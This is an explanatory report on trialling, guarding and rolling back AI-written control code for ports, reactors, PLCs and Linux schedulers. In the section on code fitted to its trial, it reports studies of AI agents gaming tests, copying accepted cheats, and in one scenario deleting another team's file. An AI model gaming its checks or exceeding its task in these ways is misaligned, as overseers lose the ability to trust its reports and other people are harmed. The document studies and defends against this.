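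A port often has longer to test new code. If each simulated day takes a minute to run, 200 days take over three hours on one computer and ten minutes on 20. If the next big ship is four hours away, the port can wait ten minutes for the results.

Gill and colleagues suggest running simulations in parallel and using simpler, faster models. Simplifying is risky if it removes the behavior being tested. A reactor model that jumps straight to the final temperature is fast, but it can't show the temperature overshooting it. Vyas and colleagues conclude that their approach is too slow for equipment that must respond within milliseconds, and that engineers would need to work out those responses in advance.

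The real plant also keeps changing while the model works out its next command. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a language model control two small heaters and a simulated copy of them. A decision took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12 seconds with the copy. The copy paused while the model worked, but the real heaters kept following the last command, so the model's information went out of date and it needed more retries. With GPT-3.5, the average temperature error was 1.03 degrees on the real heaters and 0.62 on the copy. A conventional controller also did worse on the real heaters, with an error of 0.76 degrees compared with 0.21 on the copy, so the delay can't explain the whole difference.

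Meanwhile, something else has to control the plant. In *LITHE* (2026), a robot's existing controller ran 1,000 times a second while the computer compiled each AI-written replacement, and the robot missed no deadlines when the new code took over. This works if the old code is still safe to use. If a breakdown has made it unsafe, a simple fallback controller or a person should take over the affected decisions.

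At the port, a dispatcher could assign cranes to any ship that might need one from the far side of crane 4, while the library handles the rest. In the reactor, reducing the inflow slows the release of heat and gives the trial more time, but it also reduces production somewhat. Before installing the new function, the system should compare the plant's current state with the state it assumed at the start of the trial. If crane 2 has failed since then, the port has only four working cranes, but the function passed its test with five.

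## Which faults does a trial catch, and which get past it?

A trial reliably finds faults that appear in almost any run. Other faults can go undetected even in a long trial in an accurate simulator, and most of them need a different kind of check.

| Fault | How it arises | Does a trial expose it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or endless loop | A slip in the code or an unexpected input | Usually, within a few runs | A time limit on every live call |
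| Type or interface error | Two pieces of code disagree about the data that passes between them | Usually, often before the code runs | One shared definition of the data |
| Gross breach of a constraint | The code ignores a rule | Yes, if the pass criterion includes the rule | Fixed code that checks every answer |
| Large loss of performance | The method doesn't suit the job | Yes, if the trial measures it | Monitoring in live use |
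| Untried condition | Nobody included the situation | No | Held-out and randomly generated conditions |
| Slow fault | A small error builds up over days or months | Only if the trial lasts long enough | Soak tests |
| Interaction fault | Two functions work alone but conflict when combined | Not if each has its own trial | Regression runs of the whole library |
| Code fitted to the trial | The model or the search finds a way to pass without doing the job | No, and the results may look excellent | Held-out conditions and independent review |
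| Different behavior under test and in use | Accident or intent | No | Checks during operation and independent review |

### Faults that appear in almost any run

A fault that affects one run in five has about one chance in 70,000 of staying hidden through 50 independent runs, as long as something in the trial can detect it. Crashes, wrong data types and large slowdowns are easy to detect. So is a broken constraint, once somebody has written it down.

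Interface errors are common in code with several parts. A scheduler for sched_ext, the Linux feature for loading new schedulers, has one part inside the kernel and another outside. Zhang counted 71,278 lines of code in 14 published schedulers, split almost evenly between the two parts. If a name or type doesn't match between them, the scheduler can fail to build or load. MorphSched, Zhang's system for generating schedulers, therefore starts by writing a shared definition of the data that both parts must use.

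If code doesn't compile or load, MorphSched repairs the code and keeps the idea behind it. The system looks for another idea if the code runs but misses its performance target.

An interface error can still get through if no test uses the part that doesn't match.

### Conditions never tried

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world after passing the company's validator. Engineers wrote the update, not a language model, but CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes in unusual detail how a fault can pass several checks.

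CrowdStrike's program runs partly in the Windows kernel and looks for signs of an attack by comparing activity on the computer with rules that the company sends out. In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in field 21, because the program didn't need to look at the missing value.

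| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | All 12 fixed test cases used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | It used a rule that matched any value in any field |
| First live updates | Their rules also had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validator | It compared new rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields |

One of the two rules in the July 19 update required a specific value in field 21. The program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and the computer crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online.

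The stress test used a rule that matches everything, which gives the program a lot of work but was the easiest possible test for field 21. The validator examined the dangerous rule but relied on the definition that contained the mistake, much as Agents4PLC's properties contained the same misinterpretation of signal X22 as the gripper program. Several successful live updates then made the new rule type look safer than it was.

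CrowdStrike has since added tests that put a specific value in each field of every rule type. This is better than adding a test for field 21 alone, because nobody has to guess which field is dangerous. A port could likewise give every input to `assign_cranes` an unusual value at least once. That might still miss the faulty revision, which goes wrong only when a dead crane, a ship's position and its need for cranes combine in a particular way. Checking which lines of code the tests run wouldn't help either, because every line of the faulty revision runs on an ordinary busy day.

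The best general defense is to test the code under held-out conditions, preferably from a different source. Çetinkaya and colleagues tested the scheduling rules their search produced on problems generated in a different way and on published benchmark problems.

However, held-out conditions have the same gaps as their source. If no crane broke down last year, testing on held-out days from that year won't show how the code handles a big ship beside a broken crane. Randomly generated quays can fill some of these gaps, but only within the generator's limits, so a generator that can't place a broken crane on the rail will never produce this case.

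### Slow faults

Some faults need time to develop. A counter, for example, works until it passes the largest number that its type can hold:

| What it counts | Type of number | Time until it overflows |
|---|---|---|
| PLC scans of 10 ms | 16-bit signed | 5.5 minutes |
| Milliseconds | 32-bit signed | 25 days |
| PLC scans of 10 ms | 32-bit signed | 249 days |
| Ships, at ten a day | 16-bit signed | 9 years |

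A two-day trial would reach only the first of these overflows. Starting the trial with the counter just below its limit is much quicker, but the tester has to know that the counter exists and be able to set it.

Behavior at the limit also depends on the system that runs the code. When Kim and colleagues ran the same PLC programs on two systems, the detailed records of five runs differed because one system checked for overflow while the other let the number wrap around to the opposite end of its range. The verdicts still agreed, but such a difference could matter in a longer run. A trial should therefore use the same execution system as the live controller.

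Memory leaks take longer to find. A program leaks memory when it keeps reserving more without releasing it. Engineers look for leaks with a soak test, which runs the program under a steady load for days.

In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran 50-hour load tests on four AI-written services. Memory use grew and responses slowed in all four. In a larger study, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026) had AI tools write services in JavaScript, Python and Rust, checked them with functional tests and then ran each for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in most of them, while changes in speed varied. The likely causes in the code included stored data that grew without limit and missing clean-up steps.

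Memory use goes up and down all the time, so Santos and colleagues used two statistics to find the trend. The Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of readings:

*S* = pairs in which the later reading is higher − pairs in which it is lower

Sen's slope then estimates the rate of growth as the median slope over all pairs:

slope = median of (*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*) / (*tⱼ* − *tᵢ*)

Suppose a function uses 200, 206, 203, 212 and 215 megabytes at 12-hour intervals. Of the ten pairs of readings, nine rise and one falls, so *S* = 8. The median slope is about 0.28 megabytes an hour. If the function is limited to 1,000 megabytes and keeps growing at that rate, it will run out of memory about 116 days after the test. A real test needs far more than five readings, and the growth may level off or speed up later. Even so, two days of testing can give a warning months ahead.

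The human-written services that Santos and colleagues examined for comparison showed similar or stronger trends, so this weakness isn't specific to AI-written code. If a port replaces a function every week, each restart clears the leaked memory, which can hide the leak. It becomes a problem only when the port stops making changes and one version runs for months.

Some queue faults also take time to appear. A revised queue function that always serves the ship needing the fewest cranes first would lower the average wait, but a ship that needs three cranes would get them only when no smaller ship is waiting. That ship might wait two days in a simulated week with a quiet weekend, and could wait for weeks in a busy month. Checking the port's limit of six extra hours for any ship would expose this fault, but only if the trial includes a long enough busy spell. In Zhang's example for the database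 Redis, the plan that the model writes before any code includes a guard against starvation, the term for this kind of indefinite wait.

Performance can also worsen from one revision to the next. Zhang describes how a model that keeps repairing code to satisfy the kernel's verifier tends to add redundant conditions, which slow the scheduler down. If a gate allows each version to be up to 2% slower than the one before, the function could be 49% slower after 20 revisions without ever having failed a test. To prevent this, the gate can compare each version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

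A 48-hour soak test is too long for most emergencies. The port could admit the function while running a second copy in a simulator at 20 times normal speed. The copy would get through ten days of calls in 12 hours, so many slow faults would show up there before they appeared in the live function. The simulator wouldn't reveal faults that depend on real equipment, such as those caused by a sensor whose readings drift over a month.

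### Two sound functions that conflict

Two revisions can each work well with the existing library but fail when combined. In the imaginary terminal, where crane 4 has broken down in the middle of the rail, the berth function holds a slot at the quay for each ship while `assign_cranes` looks for cranes.

A model proposes two candidates. The revised `assign_cranes` counts crane 4 as an obstacle, and if a ship has held a slot for 30 minutes without getting enough cranes, it lowers the ship's requirement to the number of cranes that can reach it. The revised berth function keeps the quay from standing idle by giving a ship's slot to the next ship if the first has held it for 15 minutes without getting any cranes. The first ship then rejoins the queue.

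On a busy day, a ship that needs three cranes gets a slot at the right end:

| `assign_cranes` | Berth function | What happens to the big ship |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Starts at once with two working cranes and the dead one, and takes 18 hours |
| Revised | Old | Waits 30 minutes, gets two cranes and finishes after 18.5 hours |
| Old | Revised | Starts at once with two working cranes and the dead one, and takes 18 hours |
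| Revised | Revised | Loses its slot after 15 minutes, every time |

With both revisions in place, the ship never holds a slot for 30 minutes, so its requirement never drops. The ship can't start until the queue is short enough for it to keep a slot. Neither revision breaks a constraint, and both pass if the port tests them separately against the current library.

Two functions can also correct for the same problem. Suppose one revision makes the crane function report 18 hours instead of 12 for a big ship at the right end of the quay, because only two cranes can reach it. Another revision makes the berth function multiply the reported times there by 1.5, for the same reason. Either change alone would reserve the quay for the correct 18 hours, but together they reserve it for 27, leaving it empty for nine.

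Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that coordination is difficult for models even within a single program. In equipment-positioning tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 1.7% of simulated runs on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones, where independent jobs share equipment. In materials-handling tasks, the figures were 0% and 32%. Shared equipment may explain only part of the difference, because the hard tasks also have many more signals.

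The best defense is a regression run, which repeats old tests after a change to check whether what used to work still does. To catch interaction faults, the run has to test the whole library as it will be after the change, not just the new function. Five candidates awaiting a decision could produce 32 different libraries, depending on which ones the gate admits. The port can avoid testing all 32 by deciding on one candidate at a time and testing the next against the updated library. If a full run takes ten minutes, five candidates take 50 minutes.

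In the example, whichever revision came second would fail, but only if the run included a busy day with a big ship at the right end. A regression run can find a conflict only under conditions that trigger it. It can also reject good code, because some old results should change. With crane 4 out of service, a test that still requires cranes 4, 5 and 6 for the big ship is wrong, and someone has to update it before relying on the run.

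### Code fitted to its trial

A search that keeps any code that passes its tests will sometimes keep code that passes for the wrong reason. Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a system introduced in 2009, made random edits to a faulty program until it passed its tests. Its developers later reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined these repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* and found correct repairs for only two of the bugs. Most of the repairs amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Some of the test scripts had checked only that the program ended normally, not its output.

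Qi and colleagues built a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct repairs as GenProg. Language models write much better repairs, but Ahmed and colleagues found that some of these repairs still pass a test without fixing the bug.

AI-designed systems code can also exploit the program that scores it. *Let the Barbarians In* describes code that made data transfers cheaper by leaving out some of the data. A gate that selects code by score alone would choose it over code that transfers all the data.

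An unusually high score can be a sign that a program is cheating, if engineers know roughly what scores are possible. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the best programs that several search methods found for a benchmark task called CloudCast scored between 0.0095 and 0.0098 on average. If a new program for that task scored 0.015, someone should read its code before accepting it. This check would miss a program that cheats only a little and scores 0.0099.

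Some code does well in a trial because it has information that it won't have in live use. NIST calls the same problem "solution contamination" in tests of AI agents. Suppose the port replays last month's arrivals from a file, and the candidate can read the whole file. It can keep three cranes free for a ship that will arrive two hours early, even though that information wouldn't be available on a real quay. The average wait falls in the trial and rises again in live use. Held-out days don't help if the candidate can read their files too. The trial should give the candidate only the information that the live system would have at that moment.

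A reviewer who didn't write the code can look for such tricks directly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system in which a separate AI agent judges whether each candidate that passes evaluation solves the problem or exploits the test. Vesper doesn't build later candidates on flagged ones, because a single exploit with an inflated score could shape the rest of the search.

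*EvilGenie* (2025) compares several ways of catching programs that game their tests, including hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files. The best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the damage from cheating or to find every case. A check for edited files will catch a program that rewrites the test, but not one that has memorized the answers. Hidden tests should catch memorized answers, but they may not show why the code failed. A gate can use all of these methods and send the code to a person when their results differ.

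Reviewers make mistakes too, as the second model in ALLSTaR did when it missed a few of the faulty radio schedulers. Even a correct rejection may not be the end of the matter, because other agents can copy the rejected code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work:

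| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, and told that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| An AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |

The rows come from different experiments, so the similar figures of 33% and 34% don't show that the reviewer had no effect. But rejection didn't stop the cheating. A port should keep rejected cheats out of the material it shows the model, and its feedback should describe the requirement the code failed, not the code. A cheat already in the library is a bigger risk, because it will appear as accepted work to any model that reads the library for examples.

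The choice of model also makes a large difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

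| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the second-highest success rate in PLCWorld, where models got one attempt and no feedback, so they had little opportunity to game the test. An operator who chose a model by its PLCWorld score alone could therefore pick one that often cheats when it works as an agent.

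A low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate at a port. A third of Vaid's agents cheated in the first round when told that passing the visible tests was enough, and models are told something similar at many gates. The port would be safer measuring the rate at its own gate by having a person read a sample of the accepted functions.

Code can also behave differently under test than in live use, by accident or by design. More trials of the same kind are unlikely to reveal this, so an operator has to rely on continued checks during operation and on independent review, which can miss a well-hidden fault.

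### Checks during operation

An invariant is a condition that should hold at all times, such as that no crane has to pass another. Fixed code that the model can't change can check invariants while the system is running, including in situations that nobody thought to put in a trial. After the outage, CrowdStrike added a check of this kind, which confirms that an input exists before the program reads it. This check would have prevented the crash even if nobody had tested field 21.

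The port could check these invariants:

| Fault | Invariant | When the check notices |
|---|---|---|
| `assign_cranes` ignores the dead crane | No assigned crane has to pass another | Before a crane moves |
| A function leaks memory | It uses no more than 500 megabytes | About ten weeks before memory runs out, at the rate in the earlier example |
| The slot and crane timers conflict | No ship loses its slot more than twice | When a ship loses its slot for the third time |
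| The queue starves big ships | No ship waits more than 24 hours | After 24 hours |

The crane check is the most useful because it prevents the harm. If a queue keeps being passed over, the waiting-time check detects it only after a ship has lost a day. A tighter limit would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms when the port is busy.

Checking an invariant requires accurate data. If crane 4's position sensor has lost power, a check that reads live positions might miss the crane on the rail. The check should treat a missing position as a possible obstacle and refuse any assignment that would take another crane past crane 4's last known position. This may delay a few ships unnecessarily until somebody checks the quay.

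The check also needs a safe response to fall back on. If it rejects cranes 5, 6 and 3 from `assign_cranes`, fixed code can return `WAIT` instead and alert a dispatcher. Replacing a single answer doesn't fix a queue that starves some jobs, because each decision is acceptable on its own and the fault is in the rule that produces them.

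## How is a bad function taken out again?

A fixed check can block a bad answer, but the function that produced it stays in the library. To remove the function, an operator needs a rollback, which returns the system to the version it used before a change. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep every version. Nobody may edit a stored version, so version 1 today is exactly the code that ran last month.
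2. Use a pointer to name the active version. The scheduler calls whichever version the pointer names, and installing a new function only moves the pointer.
3. Record the reason for each move, along with the trial results and the versions of the other functions in that trial.
4. Watch for a trigger, such as a broken invariant.
5. Move the pointer back between two calls, so that no decision mixes code from both versions.
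6. Check that every computer runs the old version, that the problem has stopped, and that the old version suits present conditions.

MAFIG's update only adds functions to its library, so that system would need most of these steps before it could remove one.

The last check matters because the plant may have changed since the old version last ran. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a library of controllers written by a language model. The system keeps the current controller only if it passes a formal check for the case at hand. Otherwise it looks for a stored controller that passes, or generates a new one. On simple grid maps, the model's controllers passed in about 90% of new cases. Checking a stored controller was 15 to 103 times as fast as computing one for that case.

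### Who or what pulls the trigger

The first breach of a hard constraint should trigger a rollback automatically, and a dispatcher should be able to trigger one at any time. The model that wrote the function may request a rollback but shouldn't be able to cancel one, since it could then put its own code back.

Performance varies from day to day, so a performance trigger needs a threshold. Suppose ships at the port wait eight hours on average, the daily average has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, and a bad function raises the mean to 11 hours. If days are independent and normally distributed, a rule that acts on any single day above a limit does this:

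| Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch the bad function |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 hours | 6 days | 1.2 days |
| 11 hours | 44 days | 2 days |
| 12.5 hours | 2 years | 6.3 days |

A low limit makes sense if the old function still works well, because a false alarm then does little harm. After a breakdown, though, the old function may be worse than the new one.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, tested such a trigger on a simulated two-armed robot. Its skills were trained neural networks, not AI-written code. In each of four runs, the researchers deliberately damaged three updates. The system restored the previous version whenever the robot's score fell more than 15% below its recent median. The trigger caught nine of the 12 bad updates and raised no false alarms. All three misses came in one run, where the scores fell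 by only 6% to 13.4%.

A gate that tested each update on 30 separate episodes before release stopped all 12 damaged updates, although Qin and colleagues had made the damage so large that the gate was almost certain to catch it. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged updates. Having both a gate and rollback is still worthwhile, because a rollback can begin only after the bad version has done some harm.

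### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Removing new code can make matters worse. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes such a case at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, where human engineers had written the code.

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. The servers still held the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

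A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on August 1, the seven handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders. Knight's engineers then rolled back the seven updated servers by uninstalling the new code. Customers' orders still carried the flag, and those servers still held Power Peg, so it started there too.

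In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. The old code had been harmless while nothing set the flag, so reverting to it was safe only if Knight also stopped the flagged orders.

Better triggers for stopping the program would have helped. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The program had no automatic halt, and the technical staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server.

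### Why control code is harder to roll back

Control code remembers things from one scan to the next, and the old version may misread what the new one remembered. Suppose a model adds a check to the gripper program and renumbers its steps:

| Step | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the gripper | Close the gripper |
| 2 | Raise the lift | Check that the gripper holds a part |
| 3 | Carry the part to the next station | Raise the lift |
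| 4 | | Carry the part to the next station |

If the rollback comes during step 3, when the new version has just started to raise the lift, the old version reads the same step number and drives sideways with the lift still down. Resetting the step to 1 isn't safe either, because the gripper is already holding a part. Timers cause similar trouble. If a ten-minute mixing timer has reached seven minutes and the old version restarts it from zero, the batch mixes for 17 minutes.

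Outputs can also jump. Many controllers add a response to the current error to a stored term that builds up over time:

valve opening = *K* × error + stored term

Suppose the new version holds a valve at 60%, *K* is 2 and the error is 5. If the old version still has a stored term of 25 from last week, its first output is 35%, and the valve drops 25 points in one scan. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which sets the stored term to 60 − 2 × 5 = 50 just before the switch so the old version also starts at 60%.

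A rollback can easily miss some of the state. When Qin and colleagues' system restored an older skill, it didn't rebuild the record of that skill's best score, so the record could still refer to the version the system had just removed.

Software cannot undo a physical effect, such as a chemical already added to the tank. If there is time, the operator should wait for a safe point, such as the end of a batch, before switching. If there isn't, a fallback controller that needs no memory of the sequence can bring the plant to a known state first.

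### Changing a PLC program while it runs

Many PLCs accept an online change, which replaces part of a program without stopping it. In CODESYS, an online change loads only the changed parts into the controller, according to the manual page *Command*. The page warns that an online change could damage the plant or injure or kill people.

The hazards come mostly from skipping the restart. The controller doesn't repeat start-up routines such as homing, in which a machine moves to a reference point to find its position. Pointers, variables that hold the memory address of other data, keep their old values and can give wrong readings if the change has affected that data. Beckhoff's *Performing an Online Change* gives the same warnings for its controllers, and its software shows a dialog if a change would move variables in memory. Schneider Electric's *Online Change* notes that the code may behave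 differently than after a full initialization because the machine keeps its state.

A rollback by online change carries the same hazards as the original change, and it may be impossible. For example, CODESYS does not allow an online change that turns an on-delay timer into an off-delay timer, and requires a full download instead. An engineer can get around this by renaming the timer as well, but the controller then treats it as a new variable and loses the elapsed time.

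Rockwell Automation's controllers can return to the old logic more quickly. When an engineer tests an edit, the controller runs the new logic and keeps the original in memory, and an "untest" command switches back. For programs made of steps and transitions, Rockwell Automation's *Sequential Function Chart Online Editing* advises engineers to add initialization logic, because after a switch the elements of one version start in whatever state the other left them. If someone changes a parameter while testing the new version, it also changes in the original, so untesting restores the old logic but keeps the new value.

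Rockwell Automation's *Edit a Safety Application* says to edit safety code online only if necessary, and to keep such edits minor. The operator must protect people by some other means during the edit, then revalidate everything the edit affects before returning to normal operation. Removing a bad edit is also an edit, so an emergency rollback of a safety function needs that other protection too.

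### Automatic reversion in sched_ext

With sched_ext, Linux can remove a bad scheduler without waiting for a person, because the kernel returns to its default scheduler after an error or a stalled task. According to the Linux kernel documentation, it does the same if the program that loaded the scheduler ends or someone presses the key combination SysRq-S.

A watchdog timer detects the stalls by regularly looking for tasks that have waited too long. A bad scheduler could also keep the watchdog from running, so the kernel checks for that too. A sample log from the developer Heo shows the kernel disabling a scheduler after the watchdog had failed to check in for 5.001 seconds. In a worse case, the scheduler sends all processors to one crowded queue and locks them up. A later change to the Linux kernel lets its lockup detector remove the scheduler when this happens.

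During the handover, the kernel runs tasks in a simple "bypass" mode, by default in turns of five milliseconds. It also saves debugging information.

This works well partly because the default scheduler needs little from the one it replaces. The waiting tasks are still in memory, and the default scheduler can run them in any order. A stalled task is delayed by a few seconds, which might be too long for a crane or a reactor.

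The watchdog also detects only stalls. If the limit is five seconds, a scheduler that gives each background task a brief turn every four seconds never triggers it, however slow those tasks become. Zhang notes that a scheduler may eventually trigger the watchdog by starving background work, but MorphSched's own limit on lost throughput is much stricter. Catching a slow scheduler in live use requires a separate monitor, like the circuit breaker in SchedCP's design.

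### The Simplex architecture

A fast-moving machine needs a fallback that takes over before anything goes wrong. The Simplex architecture provides one by combining an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted controller, and a switch between them. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way to change control software safely while the system runs, and Sha (2001) presents the general idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

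*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but unproven, and the other is slow but proven correct. Fixed code checks whether the fast program has produced a sorted list in time, and uses the slow program if it hasn't. Often nobody can check a control command for correctness this way, so the switching code instead checks whether the trusted controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

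Suppose AI-written code drives crane 3 along the rail toward the dead crane 4. The trusted controller only brakes, and it slows the crane by *b* = 0.2 meters per second every second. At speed *v*, the crane needs *v*²/2*b* meters to stop. Every half second, the switch calculates the gap *d*′ and speed *v*′ that the next command would produce, and allows the command only if

*d*′ − *v*′²/2*b* ≥ 0.5 meters

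At a steady 0.8 meters per second, the crane travels 0.4 meters between checks and needs 1.6 meters to stop:

| Gap now | Gap at the next check | Left over after braking from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.6 m | 1.0 m | Allow |
| 2.6 m | 2.2 m | 0.6 m | Allow |
| 2.2 m | 1.8 m | 0.2 m | Brake now, and stop with 0.6 m to spare |

A simpler rule, such as braking when the gap falls to one meter, would let crane 3 hit crane 4 at about 0.5 meters per second. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) states the general requirement that the monitor must switch early enough for the fallback to prevent the violation.

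The rule works only if its figure for braking deceleration is accurate. If a wet rail halves the deceleration to 0.1 m/s², crane 3 needs 3.2 meters to stop, and starting to brake at 2.2 meters is too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so that the original fallback no longer works. Emergencies that call for new code often involve such failures.

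Using 0.1 in the rule from the start would be safer, but the crane would then have to start braking more than four meters away. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this kind of restriction for mobile robots by calculating the recoverable states for the robot's current situation and choosing among several trusted controllers. This gives the untrusted controller more freedom. The system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the untrusted controller was a learned one.

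Too much caution can make the new code useless. Qin and colleagues also built a safety layer that checked every command to their simulated robots. On five of six tasks it removed at least 98% of the violations, mostly by replacing whole commands with zero, and the robots completed no tasks. Even without the layer, they succeeded on only one task, and rarely. Anyone testing a switching rule should therefore count finished jobs as well as violations.

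### Fallbacks for AI-written and learned controllers

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model rewrites a simulated robot's controller between attempts. If the new code doesn't compile or load, the previous working controller stays in use. If the new code fails while running, the robot gets a command of zero for that step. Zero is a reasonable fallback for a robot arm, but in a reactor it could close the cooling valve.

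*GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern at several levels of a system for engineering and operations. AI agents make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and validated solvers serve as the fallback. The paper also cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is that identical copies of software all contain the same fault. A fallback for AI-written code should therefore come from a different source, since the same model could repeat its misunderstanding in the fallback.

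Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a switch of this kind stays reliable even if the operator replaces the model behind it. The switch has to calculate the whole set of safe commands from its own information alone, before it considers any proposal. If a proposal is outside the set, the switch uses the fallback instead, and the model must have no other route to the motors. In the rail example, with a gap of 2.6 meters, the set contains every command up to an acceleration of about 0.046 meters per second squared. Repeated attempts by the model don't change that set, whereas they make a switch that tests each proposal separately less reliable, as they do a gate.

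The small risk in each calculation adds up over time. If the set is wrong once in a million calculations and the switch recalculates it every half second, Wan and colleagues' formula gives a chance of violation of at most 0.72% per hour, plus the fallback's own risk of failure.

They also prove a limit that applies when sensors are missing. Suppose crane 4's position sensor is dead, so the switch gets the same input whether the rail is blocked or clear. If the switch lets crane 3 through at most 1% of the time when the rail is blocked, it can let crane 3 through at most 1% of the time when the rail is clear. No algorithm can get around this limit without more information, such as a report from someone who has looked at the rail.

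### Withdrawing `assign_cranes` after forty containers

The faulty `assign_cranes`, now called version 2, has been active for six days when the 900-container ship berths at the right end. The function assigns cranes 5, 6 and 3 to the ship. The scheduler then gives 14 of the first 40 containers to crane 5, 14 to crane 6 and 12 to crane 3. An interlock stops crane 3 beside the dead crane 4. After 22 minutes, a dispatcher sees that crane 3 has moved no containers and triggers a rollback.

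| | State at the rollback | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 18 containers | On shore | Nothing, because the moves were correct |
| 2 containers | Hanging from cranes 5 and 6 | The cranes finish these moves before taking new orders |
| 8 containers | Waiting for cranes 5 and 6 | The assignments stand |
| 12 containers | Waiting for crane 3 | The scheduler gives them to cranes 5 and 6 |
| Crane 3 | Stopped beside crane 4 | It drives back to the ships on its own side |
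| Berth plan | Allows 12 hours for the ship | It changes to 18 hours |

Moving the pointer restores version 1 for future calls, but the orders that version 2 has already issued stay in force until something cancels them. The switch also cannot recover the 22 minutes that crane 3 could have spent on another ship.

Version 1 has its own fault: it assigns the dead crane, crane 4, to ships. A dispatcher can fix this without new code by turning on crane 4's `busy` flag. Version 1 then skips crane 4 but still counts it as an obstacle, as the correct repair does. The dispatcher must also make sure that nothing in the scheduler clears the flag because crane 4 has no job. The big ship keeps cranes 5 and 6, with its requirement lowered to two cranes.

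Three other functions joined the library during those six days. The record of each trial shows what depends on version 2:

- A new berth function sends big ships to the right end, because in its trial version 2 always found three cranes for them there. It has to go too, in the same step as version 2. Otherwise it will keep sending ships to a place where they have to wait.
- A new tug function books tugs for the departure times in the berth plan. It never calls `assign_cranes`, but its trial used the new berth function. The port should suspend it until it passes again with the old one.
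- A new truck function sends trucks to whichever cranes are working. It passed its trial with both versions of `assign_cranes` and doesn't use the berth plan, so it can stay.

Settings are easier to miss. If an engineer spent those six days tuning the truck speeds to suit version 2, a rollback will restore the earlier speeds only if the library stores versions of settings as well as functions.

Version 2 should stay in storage, marked as withdrawn, so that engineers can study it, but it shouldn't be among the examples given to a model for writing the next revision. The port should also add the case of the big ship beside a broken crane to its trials, then rerun them on the restored library. The port can withdraw version 2 before that run finishes, as long as a dispatcher assigns cranes by hand until then.

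## Who approves the change, and what do industry practice and the rules require?

Suppose the port had required an engineer to approve version 2 of `assign_cranes` before it entered the library. The engineer would have seen one plausible new line and might have approved it. During the review, the old version would have kept assigning ships a broken crane.

Research systems for scheduling tend to leave out human approval. MAFIG adds a function once it passes the trial, and SchedCP's design lets a scheduler go live after a series of automatic checks. Makers of industrial programming tools usually describe an engineer reviewing the code, and the standards for safety functions require someone to authorize each change.

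### Why admit code automatically, and why ask an engineer?

A 20-minute review takes about 3,600 times as long as MAFIG needs to write the code. At night, the engineer who knows the quay may also be an hour away. An engineer's review can't replace a trial, because a computer can check `assign_cranes` on every arrangement of cranes and ships, while a person might work through a dozen.

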